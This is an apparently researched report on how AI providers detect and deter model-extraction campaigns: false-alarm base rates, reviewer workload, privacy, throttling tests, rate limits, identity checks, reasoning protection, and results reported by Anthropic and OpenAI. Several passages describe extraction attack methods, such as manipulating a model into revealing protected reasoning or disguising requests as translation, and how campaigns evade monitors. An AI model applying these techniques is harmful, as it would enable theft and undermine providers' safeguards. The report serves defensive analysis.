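The result depends heavily on π and *f*, as these examples with 100,000 accounts and 90% detection show:

| Colluding accounts | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Guilty share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 50 | 0.01% | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| 3,500 | 1% | 3,150 | 965 | 77% |

The last row uses the peak number of accounts in Alibaba's campaign. The same detector would give investigators a good list of suspects for a campaign of that size but a very poor one for a campaign with 50 accounts.

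A false-alarm rate also means little unless the reader knows what each decision covers. The detector in the example makes 100,000 decisions each time it runs, while Khilar's monitor makes one decision a week about the whole population. At the 1.9% rate measured on the untouched weeks, the monitor would raise about one false alarm a year, but each alarm flags a whole group of accounts. Khilar estimates that the version that checks up to 20 groups would flag about 160 honest accounts a week in a population of 100,000. That estimate extrapolates from populations of a few hundred accounts, and no version worked reliably when so few accounts were colluding.

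If 100,000 honest accounts each filled one traffic window a week, MMD would produce 300 false alarms a week, the fewest of the methods that Liu and colleagues compared. CAP, an older extraction detector that they adapted to text, would produce the most, at 16,800.

### What reviewers have to do

If a reviewer needs 20 minutes per account, checking the 1,045 accounts in the first example takes about 350 hours. This is a week's work for nine people, or nearly eight hours for each guilty account they find. At an assumed $60 an hour, the review costs $21,000, about 50 times as much as embedding the first 256 tokens of every query that week. Checking 16,800 false alarms in a week would take 140 reviewers.

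Frequent false alarms also make people worse at judging alarms. Layman and Roden (2023) asked participants to judge simulated alarms from a system that detects network intrusions. For one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86% were. The second group worked 40% more slowly, and the share of its "real attack" verdicts that were correct was 47% lower. Part of that drop would occur even if both groups made mistakes at the same rate, because the second group had more false alarms to mistake for attacks. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised. In the example with 50 colluding accounts, 96% of the alarms are false, a higher share than either group faced.

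Reading the flagged prompts won't always show whether a customer is extracting the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body that leading AI developers founded, describes common extraction methods, such as asking a model to show its reasoning, to criticise another model's reasoning or to explain how it grades answers. It notes that each also has benign uses. For instance, a company testing its own chatbot may ask a stronger model to grade thousands of answers and explain the grades. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that heavy use isn't conclusive either. A reviewer may therefore have to check payment and network records or contact the customer, which takes much longer than 20 minutes.

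A provider can reduce the workload in two ways without changing the detector. One is to handle alarms by cause. Klaus Julisch found in 2003 that a few dozen persistent causes usually accounted for over 90% of a network intrusion system's alarms. A provider that learns why a university's test runs trigger the monitor can record the explanation and skip the investigation when the same alarms recur. It should limit this exemption to the accounts and tasks it has checked, since an extraction campaign could otherwise use it to avoid investigation.

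The other is to require a second kind of evidence before a person reviews an account. Suppose a check of payment and network data also flags 80% of the colluding accounts and 2% of the honest ones. Of the original 1,045 accounts, 36 colluding and 20 honest ones remain, so 64% are colluding and reviewers need about 19 hours instead of 350. The overall detection rate falls from 90% to 72%. The gain is smaller if the same honest customers tend to fail both checks, as a team of coworkers might.

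### Storing and pooling customers' text

Monitoring gives a provider a reason to keep text that it might otherwise delete. Khilar's monitor compares each week's traffic with that of the previous four weeks, but it could store the earlier traffic as 600 averages and a 600 × 600 covariance matrix, which take up about 1.4 MB, instead of keeping the text. To set its threshold, it needs only the scores from past weeks. A provider that deletes text after 30 days can therefore keep running the test, although its reviewers can no longer read the older queries.

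Keeping embeddings instead of text gives customers only limited protection. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues showed that a program could reconstruct 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. Khilar's monitor hides individual queries better by adding up all of an account's queries, but if an account has made only one query, the sum still describes that query.

Customers with zero-data-retention contracts are harder to monitor. If the contract allows it, the provider could keep a running sum for each account as queries arrive and discard the text at once. If it leaves these customers out, attackers who obtain such a contract escape query monitoring. If it stops offering these contracts, hospitals and law firms may be unable to use the service. OpenAI requires customers to apply for zero retention, so part of the check happens before there are any queries to examine.

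In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation applies when prompts or account records contain information about identifiable people. Replacing names with codes doesn't change this if someone can still link the codes to people. A provider needs a legal basis for the monitoring, may use only the data it needs, and must delete the data when that need ends. Preventing fraud can count as a legitimate interest, but the provider has to weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, which could include an automatic ban on a freelancer who depends on the service. The provider often processes personal data on behalf of business customers, so their contracts also have to permit the provider to use the text for its own security.

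Pooling queries also puts users' privacy at risk. Khilar warns that a statistic based on everyone's queries can open side channels, where the system's visible behaviour reveals something about other users. Khilar cites Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, who showed in 2024 how filters in machine-learning systems can leak private data, including users' queries. Blacklight compares each image with those from all accounts, so a sender whose image is rejected on first submission learns that someone else has probably sent nearly the same one. A text monitor that immediately refused near-copies would leak in the same way, and a customer could submit a guess at a confidential document to find out whether another customer had submitted it.

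A weekly test on thousands of queries leaks much less information, because one query hardly changes the result. The provider can also avoid revealing a match, for example by answering the query normally and sending the match to a reviewer. The operator then keeps collecting answers until the provider acts. At the average rate of Alibaba's campaign, a week's delay would give the operator another 11.5 million exchanges.

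### What to do after an alarm

The harm to a wrongly flagged customer depends on what the provider does next:

| Response | Harm to an honest customer |
|---|---|
| Human review | A stranger reads text that may be confidential |
| Extra verification | The customer spends time finding documents, and some can't provide them |
| Throttling (slowing or limiting requests) | The customer's product becomes slow or turns users away |
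| Ban | The product stops working, perhaps with no replacement ready |
| Altered answers | The customer relies on worse answers without knowing it |

A provider can compare these responses by weighing the benefit *B* of acting against a colluding account and the harm *H* of acting against an honest one. If the account has a probability *p* of being guilty, acting is worthwhile on average when pB > (1 − p)H, or

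H/B < p/(1 − p)

For the accounts in the first example, *p* is 4.3%, so the harm must be less than about 1/22 of the benefit. A short review might meet that limit, but a ban would not. In the example with 3,500 colluding accounts, *p* is 77% and the harm can be up to 3.3 times the benefit. The provider can therefore start with a mild response and use a harsher one as evidence accumulates.

Bans have limited use against extraction campaigns because resellers replace the banned accounts, as Anthropic found, and campaigns switch automatically to other routes, as the NSA, CISA and FBI reported. An honest company usually has only one account, so a mistaken ban may interrupt its work for longer than a ban interrupts a campaign. A ban also shows the campaign's operator which accounts the provider has noticed.

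Blocking individual requests does less damage, but customers who make many requests will notice even rare mistakes. Anthropic's classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), but Anthropic may still charge for legitimate requests that the classifiers block.

The three agencies also recommend subtly altering answers when a provider suspects distillation, so that the campaign gains less from them. According to *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026), providers would do this without telling the user when they are highly confident that a request is malicious. The required level of confidence matters because, if a provider altered answers for every account flagged in the first example, 22 honest customers would receive worse answers for each colluding account.

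An honest customer who is banned will notice and can appeal. One who is instead given a deliberately degraded answer, such as a subtly wrong program or a weaker analysis, may never find out and may pass the mistake on to others. Once customers know that a provider degrades answers, they also have reason to suspect that ordinary errors are deliberate.

Campaigns may be better than honest customers at noticing altered answers. The agencies report that the Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures. Suppose altered answers are correct 85% of the time instead of 90%. To have an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual 5% significance level, someone would need to send about 700 questions with known answers from each of two accounts, one affected and one not. That is a negligible share of the traffic for a campaign that sends a million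 queries a day. A customer who sends 20 a day would need more than a month to send 700, even if every answer were easy to check.

A larger alteration would harm the student model more, but it would also be easier to notice and worse for an honest customer. Even a subtle one forces the operator to keep checking answers and discard the data it no longer trusts. How much less the student learns depends on the type of alteration and how much of the data it affects. The agencies recommended the method without publishing a measurement of its effect or of the harm to honest customers.

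### Throttling at random

Khilar proposes using throttling to test whether accounts share work. The provider slows a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and watches a second group that it does not slow. If the second group's traffic rises when the first group is slowed, the two groups probably share work. Automatically moving work from a blocked account to another is called failover.

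This example covers six weeks, with the flagged group throttled in three of them. The last row gives the number of mathematics queries from the watched accounts:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged group throttled | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Queries from watched accounts | 120 | 200 | 110 | 190 | 210 | 115 |

The watched accounts send an average of 200 queries in the throttled weeks and 115 in the others. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six weeks to throttle, and only the actual choice gives a difference that large. If throttling had no effect on the watched accounts, the chance of this result would be 1 in 20.

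Khilar chose at random, with equal odds, whether to throttle in each of 12 weeks, and excluded schedules with every week or no week throttled. That left 2¹² − 2 = 4,094 possible schedules, so the smallest possible probability is about 0.02%. The watched accounts were the 50 whose deviations most closely matched those of the flagged group. Khilar compared their mathematics queries in the same week and the following week, and used the larger difference.

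Unlike ordinary monitoring, the test doesn't need a record of normal traffic. Holidays and new fashions can change the watched accounts' traffic, but those changes can match a random schedule only by chance, and the provider knows how likely that is. An operator gains nothing by starting slowly to make its campaign part of the baseline, because it can't influence the coin tosses. The provider must fix the schedule, the two sets of accounts and the measurement before the test begins.

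In simulations with WildChat data, the test gave one false result in 120 runs at a 1% threshold, about as many as expected. When the flagged group contained about half of the colluding accounts, the test detected every campaign that moved its throttled work to the other half within a week. A campaign that abandoned the work instead of moving it lost 40% of its throughput. In populations of 10,000 accounts, the flagged group already contained all 50 colluding accounts, so none were left to take over the work.

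Honest teams also triggered the test. Khilar simulated a team of 20 accounts with a shared work queue, half of them in the flagged group. When the provider slowed one account, the queue passed its tasks to another, as many companies' software does to keep a product running. The test detected the team in 82% to 98% of runs. It correctly detected that the accounts shared work, which is common among honest customers.

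The result therefore helps link accounts but is almost useless for judging their purpose. A campaign with failover is about 100 times as likely to trigger the test as a set of unrelated accounts, which adds 4.6 to the log-likelihood ratio for a common operator. The campaign is at most 1.2 times as likely to trigger it as an honest team that uses failover, which adds at most 0.2 to the log-likelihood ratio for extraction. The strength of an alarm as evidence of extraction depends on how many of the provider's honest customers use failover, which only the provider can measure.

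The test also harms customers while it runs. Khilar estimates that the provider would throttle 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected, based on the accuracy of the flagged groups in populations of about 5,000 to 7,500 accounts. If the provider slowed each of these accounts for half of the 12-week test, together they would lose 96 to 252 account-weeks of normal service. The test also lasts nearly as long as the period in which Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges from Alibaba. If a campaign moves its work to another company's model or to a cloud platform whose traffic the provider can't see, the watched accounts will show no increase.

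Khilar also simulated a test that does not slow anyone down. The provider adds one of four equally good follow-up suggestions, chosen at random, to each answer. It then checks whether an account's later queries use suggestions shown only to other accounts. When a campaign took 10% of its later queries from such suggestions, the test detected it within four weeks in 62% of runs. The test never detected a campaign with a fixed prompt, and when an honest team shared its answers, the test flagged it exactly as often as the campaign that shared answers.

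## How does query monitoring compare with simpler controls, and who uses it?

A provider can make copying a model harder without comparing queries by limiting how many queries each account sends, checking who its customers are, forbidding copying in its contracts, and withholding the outputs most useful for training. Withholding outputs works about as well against thousands of accounts as against one, while the other controls mainly make accounts more expensive to obtain or replace. Anthropic and OpenAI combine all of these with query monitoring. There is very little public evidence about what smaller providers do.

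### Rate limits and quotas

A rate limit caps how much an account can send per minute, and a quota caps its total for a day or month. Providers need both anyway, to share out computing capacity and to stop a customer's faulty program from running up a huge bill. They take almost no computing power, because the software only keeps a counter for each account. They mainly burden honest customers whose business outgrows the limit.

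Query limits work well against a single account. If a provider allows 1,000 queries a day, a copier with one account needs about 44 years to collect the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026. With 24,000 accounts, the same limit allows 24 million queries a day, so the copier can finish in 16 hours.

Lowering the limit on each account soon hurts honest customers. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba sent only about 860 queries per account on its peak day. To hold the campaign's 3,500 accounts to a combined 100,000 queries a day, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to about 29, which a programmer's coding agent can use up in minutes. The operator could also get around a lower limit by obtaining more accounts. At 100 queries a day each, 30,000 accounts would match the campaign's peak daily volume, and one reseller already ran more than 20,000.

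Limits are more effective when accounts are expensive or don't last long. If an account costs the operator *c* dollars, may send *q* queries a day and lasts *L* days, the operator pays at least *c*/(*qL*) per query for accounts, on top of the price of the queries. With invented prices, the cost of accounts for 151 million queries would be:

| Controls in place | Cost per account (*c*) | Daily limit (*q*) | Days an account lasts (*L*) | Total cost of accounts |
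|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous limit only | $5 | 1,000 | 30 | $25,000 |
| Identity checks added | $50 | 1,000 | 30 | $250,000 |
| Lower limit added | $50 | 100 | 30 | $2.5 million |
| Faster bans added | $50 | 100 | 3 | $25 million |

Each control multiplies the effect of the others. But the provider has to recognise the campaign to ban accounts faster, and that usually requires some form of monitoring.

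The protection a limit provides also depends on how many answers the copier needs. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), what the student model can do depends partly on the number of outputs collected and the computing power available to train it. But one of the small models in Khilar's experiments gained as much from 100 mathematics questions as from thousands, and no practical quota would stop a copier from asking 100 questions.

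### Identity and region checks

Looking up the country of an IP address costs very little, and it stops customers who don't try to hide their location. For national security reasons, Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The operators of the campaigns reported in 2026 got around this restriction by using resellers and accounts that appeared to be in other countries.

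Identity document checks are harder to evade. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity verification for organisations that wanted some of its more advanced models, and allowed each identity document to verify only one organisation every 90 days. To verify 3,500 organisations within 90 days, an operator would need 3,500 people's documents, and more if the provider bans some of the organisations. The operator may borrow or buy identities, but they cost more than email addresses. The provider also pays for each check and loses some honest customers who don't have the right documents or don't want to share them.

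A provider can reserve stricter checks for the sign-up routes that operators abuse most, so most other customers need not notice any difference. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because operators most commonly used these to set up fraudulent accounts.

Even a perfect identity check on a reseller doesn't show the provider who the reseller's users are.

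### Contract terms

OpenAI revised its usage policies on 20 November 2026. The policies bar customers from using OpenAI's models or their outputs to help build a competing model, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表*, 2026). The ban covers writing training data or tasks, grading and ranking answers, and selecting data. It applies even to customers who work for someone else and don't train a model, so it would cover data vendors like those that supplied SenseTime. The policies also explicitly forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning.

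Terms like these are easy to write, and most established companies will follow them. They don't deter an operator who registers thousands of accounts under false names, because the provider has nobody to sue, but they give the provider clear grounds for closing the accounts it finds.

OpenAI also requires companies to get approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. This makes relays easier to act against, because OpenAI only has to show that an account is serving outside users without approval, and doesn't have to prove that anyone is training on the answers. But the rule exempts companies that build OpenAI's models into their own apps, so an operator could try to pass off a relay as an app.

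Government penalties could reach a company that hides behind false names. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that in April a House committee unanimously approved a bill directing action to identify, punish and deter unauthorised distillation by certain foreign entities. OpenAI supports legislation that would let the US government impose sanctions. Such penalties require convincing evidence of who ran a campaign, and much of it would have to come from providers' logs.

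### Limits on what the API returns

Withholding probabilities made the simple classifiers of 2016 up to a hundred times more expensive to copy. In language models, the probabilities can also reveal part of the model itself. To choose the next token, a language model multiplies an internal list of *d* numbers, h, by a matrix W that has one row for each token in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

The result, z, contains a score for every token, which the model converts into a probability. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while *d* is only a few thousand, so the scores can't vary freely. If *d* were 2, for example, every list of scores would be a combination of the same two lists, however many tokens there were. Someone who collects enough lists can therefore work out *d* and recover W up to an unknown change of coordinates.

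In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to recover the final matrix of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the method harder to use. The change had little effect on most customers, although some developers use probabilities to estimate how confident a model is. It also did little to stop distillation, which needs only the text of the answers.

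Withholding the reasoning trace has a greater effect on distillation. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by 许 for a Chinese financial news site, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

OpenAI did a similar experiment with programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It trained two copies of one model, one on summaries and the other on full reasoning, and then gave both a short period of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. It tested them on finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and 日本時事新聞 reports these scores:

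| Test | Stage | Reasoning allowed in the test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 tokens | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | about 520,000 tokens | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 tokens | 1.5% | 13.3% |
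| SEC-bench Pro | After | about 520,000 tokens | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on full reasoning helped when the student had plenty of room to reason. When that room was limited, the student trained on summaries did better, perhaps because the other had learned to reason at length and ran out of room. Students trained on summaries also kept much of the performance in both companies' experiments. The benefit of hiding reasoning also depends on the skill. Removing reasoning from training data can more than halve a student's mathematics score without affecting its ability to write code.

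### Keeping hidden reasoning hidden

A provider that returns only a summary must still keep the full reasoning available for the next turn of a conversation. Anthropic's API sends the customer an encrypted copy, called a thinking block, which the customer's program returns with the next message. In the July campaign against OpenAI, according to the company, the operators manipulated the model's interactions so that it reproduced the protected reasoning, without breaking the encryption.

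Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a defence against this. The API checks that each thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the API returns an error. Customers can choose to have the API drop the block instead, in which case Claude continues without its earlier reasoning. OpenAI introduced a similar check with GPT-6.2.

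On some models, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use it. If Anthropic bans an account, its operator can't easily use a new account to keep extracting reasoning from the saved conversations. A large pool of accounts therefore helps less against this restriction than against a rate limit.

These checks also affect honest developers. Many programs shorten old parts of a long conversation or change the available tools halfway through, and developers may have to rewrite these programs. If the API drops the reasoning, the model has to redo it, which takes longer and costs more. Both companies offer tools for shortening conversations without losing the reasoning.

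In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) raises a broader objection about safety, arguing that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them because they often give the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. If developers can't see the reasoning, a faulty agent may run for longer before anyone stops it. This is a good argument against hiding the reasoning entirely, but a weaker one against the new checks, since both companies already showed customers summaries instead of full reasoning. A summary can still leave out the warning sign that a developer needed.

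The table compares these controls with query monitoring:

| Control | What it mainly stops | Main costs | Effect of using many accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits and quotas | Fast collection through one account | Delays for growing customers | Total allowance rises with each account |
| Identity and region checks | Mass registration and simple evasion | Fees for checks, lost sign-ups | Operator needs more identities or a reseller |
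| Contract terms | Copying by companies that honour contracts | Legal work | False names hide the responsible company |
| Withholding probabilities | Copying simple classifiers or a model's final layer | Less information for some developers | Almost none |
| Protecting reasoning | Training on full reasoning traces | Software changes, extra tokens, less insight into agents | Small, but more accounts allow more attempts |
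| Query monitoring | Campaigns with recognisable queries or links between accounts | Review, stored data, mistaken restrictions | Hides activity from tests of single accounts, but gives group tests more accounts to compare |

### Who monitors queries?

The largest AI laboratories now monitor queries for model extraction, despite the common claim that providers rarely do. In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security team noticed accounts pulling large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, and both companies blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*. By February 2026, Anthropic was using classifiers, behavioural fingerprints and tools for finding coordinated accounts. OpenAI now takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, and the number rose sharply over the summer, according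 to 日本時事新聞.

The number of bans is a poor measure of how well a provider detects extraction. A higher number could mean better detection, more campaigns, or operators replacing their accounts more often. Many bans also have nothing to do with distillation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million accounts banned for violations of all kinds in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day.

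The claim may still be true of published academic detectors. No major provider has publicly said that it uses PRADA, SEAT, the MMD test or Khilar's monitor. Providers may have borrowed ideas from this work for their private systems, but there is no public evidence either way.

There is even less evidence about smaller providers. In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine-learning systems, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to protect theirs. The interviews covered every kind of attack and took place before the market for language-model APIs grew large. There seems to be no public survey of how many API providers look for extraction today.

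Security guidance recommends monitoring but doesn't show who follows the recommendation. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes model extraction and lists countermeasures such as limiting queries, returning less detailed outputs, and logging inputs and outputs. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, covers extraction in its list of the main risks for language-model applications and recommends rate limits, restricted access to probabilities, and monitoring for unusual use of resources. A provider could follow that last recommendation by watching for high bills, but this would miss a campaign that sends two prompts a day from each account.

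Many small providers have no model to protect. They rent out computing power to run models such as Kimi or Qwen, whose parameters anyone can download, so a customer gains nothing by reconstructing the model from its answers. If few of these companies monitor queries, that would be little evidence of whether monitoring works.

### Anthropic's results in October

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave an early estimate that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Anthropic's description of the measure as "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". A campaign that collects only final answers could therefore continue undiminished without affecting the figure.

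Anthropic combined restrictions on reasoning with monitoring. Besides preserved thinking, it stopped older models from reading newer models' reasoning and added a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning. The classifier also detects disguised requests, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of the start of an attack. A limit of 1,000 queries a day, spread evenly, would allow an account about 83 queries in two hours.

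The overall figure doesn't show how much each measure contributed, but their rollout gives some clues. In October, preserved thinking applied only to accounts created since 31 August, and only on Anthropic's newest models. The classifier also covered Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which did not have preserved thinking. Any reduction on those two models must have had other causes, such as the classifier, the bans or attackers moving elsewhere. But Anthropic started with new accounts because it found the most distillation-related abuse there, so preserved thinking may have had a large effect despite its limited reach.

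The figure also depends on how much extraction Anthropic can see. If distillers took 100 million reasoning tokens before the changes, all visible to Anthropic, and afterward took 10 million by known methods and 40 million by an unknown one, Anthropic would measure a 90% reduction when the true reduction was 50%. Radar Digital notes that the estimates are Anthropic's own. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around all the new protections and didn't know how long the improvement would last.

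Since 24 September, Anthropic has again charged for certain blocked requests, but only in categories where its classifiers' false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. A distiller could pay for thousands of attempts and get nothing. An honest customer would pay for at most one wrongly blocked request in a thousand if mistakes were spread evenly, but they may be concentrated among customers whose work resembles extraction. For example, a company that asks Claude to grade answers and explain its grades could pay for far more blocked requests than average.

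### OpenAI's results in November

OpenAI measured something different. In its internal tests, AI attackers of six kinds tried to extract protected reasoning, adapting their methods to the model's responses. They had only the information available to an outside customer. 日本時事新聞 gives the average success rates:

| Reasoning the attackers tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated defences |
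|---|---|---|
| From earlier questions | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These tests measured how well a model keeps its reasoning hidden under attack. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats campaign detection separately, so linking or banning accounts appears to have contributed little or nothing to the improvement. OpenAI trained the model to refuse attempts to extract its reasoning and added classifiers that check requests, outputs and the data the model sends to outside tools, where reasoning could leak without appearing in the answer. The API now ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it.

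The classifiers are a form of query monitoring, but they look at single requests rather than at how requests relate to one another. The results don't show how much the classifiers contributed, because the model and its defences changed at the same time. Success fell by a factor of 270 for reasoning from earlier questions and by a factor of about 25 for the current question. The larger drop for earlier questions would make sense if tying reasoning to its conversation was especially effective, since this protects old reasoning more directly than new. To find out, OpenAI would have to test the same model with each defence switched off in turn.

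日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI gave no rate for legitimate requests blocked by mistake. A provider could make attackers' success rate very low by refusing almost any request that mentions reasoning, so outsiders need both rates to judge the improvement.

A low success rate also matters less to an attacker who can try many times. At the success rates in OpenAI's test of reasoning from earlier questions, 16,000 attempts would have yielded about 8,640 traces before the changes and 32 afterwards. An attacker making 3 million attempts a day would still collect about 6,000 traces daily after the changes. Real attackers may succeed more or less often than in the test, but the calculation shows why a provider should also limit repeated attempts and look for accounts that share the work.

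### Why might adoption be slow?

No survey has established why some providers don't monitor for extraction. One plausible explanation is the work that false alarms create. A large laboratory can employ reviewers and ask customers it suspects for more information, while a small provider may have only one or two people to handle every security problem. This explanation applies more to tests of accounts and groups of accounts than to classifiers for single requests, which can block one request without closing an account.

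Providers also lose revenue when they block distillers, who are paying customers and often large ones. According to 许, Anthropic gave up "meaningful revenue" by refusing distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, every trillion is worth $5 million. Anthropic acknowledged that defences are expensive and that doing nothing is often easier for a company. A small provider would face more pressure to allow the traffic if a distiller were its biggest customer.

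Promises to delete customers' text hinder monitoring of the most advanced models less than they used to. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, since June 2026 the company has required that prompts and outputs for its most capable models be stored for 30 days, even for most business customers who otherwise have zero data retention. Anthropic argues that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its examples are espionage, extortion and attempts to bypass safeguards, but the same records could help reveal an extraction campaign. Customers can still have zero retention on Anthropic's other models.

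A provider's partial view of traffic sold through cloud platforms is a harder problem to solve. Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock keep the stored text of Claude's users, so Anthropic can't freely compare it with text from its own API. But preserved thinking also covers accounts on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's platforms. A provider can therefore protect reasoning where it can't monitor queries, which may make protecting reasoning a better first investment.

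Smaller providers also have little basis for choosing a detector. No public benchmark uses labelled traffic from a real API that includes both confirmed extraction campaigns and legitimate customers who evaluate models, label data or run agents. A provider that tries a published detector has to run it on its own customers' traffic to learn the false-alarm rate. The large laboratories have the data for a better benchmark, but releasing it could expose customers' text and help people running extraction campaigns avoid detection.

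Simpler controls are probably the strongest explanation for why providers whose models reason at length might not monitor queries for extraction. Hiding the reasoning protects valuable training data in every conversation, and the provider doesn't have to decide which customers are dishonest. A provider may reasonably do this before building a system to find coordinated accounts.

### The case for monitoring anyway

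Protecting a model's reasoning still leaves its final answers available. Anthropic's student model did well on a demanding programming test even though it was trained without any full reasoning, and a copier can also use a model to grade answers or write new tasks. Rate limits apply to each account, so a copier can collect more by using more accounts. To stop a large campaign, a provider has to find the accounts behind it.

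Monitoring also helps a provider improve its other controls. OpenAI trains its models on attacks that succeeded so that they refuse similar ones, and it advises other developers to keep records of such attacks and repeat them whenever they change their defences. Its newer models block the method that the operators used in July. A provider that never examines its traffic has to wait for an outside researcher or another company to report a new method.

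Smaller providers may need query monitoring more as the large laboratories improve their defences. 许 reports that Anthropic urged other developers and hosting companies to build defences too, because distillers can move to less protected models. A small provider with a valuable model could start with query limits, restricted outputs and a search for unusual prompts shared by many accounts. The search requires only hashes and counts. More complicated tests make sense once the provider has enough traffic to measure how often they raise false alarms and enough staff to investigate the alarms.
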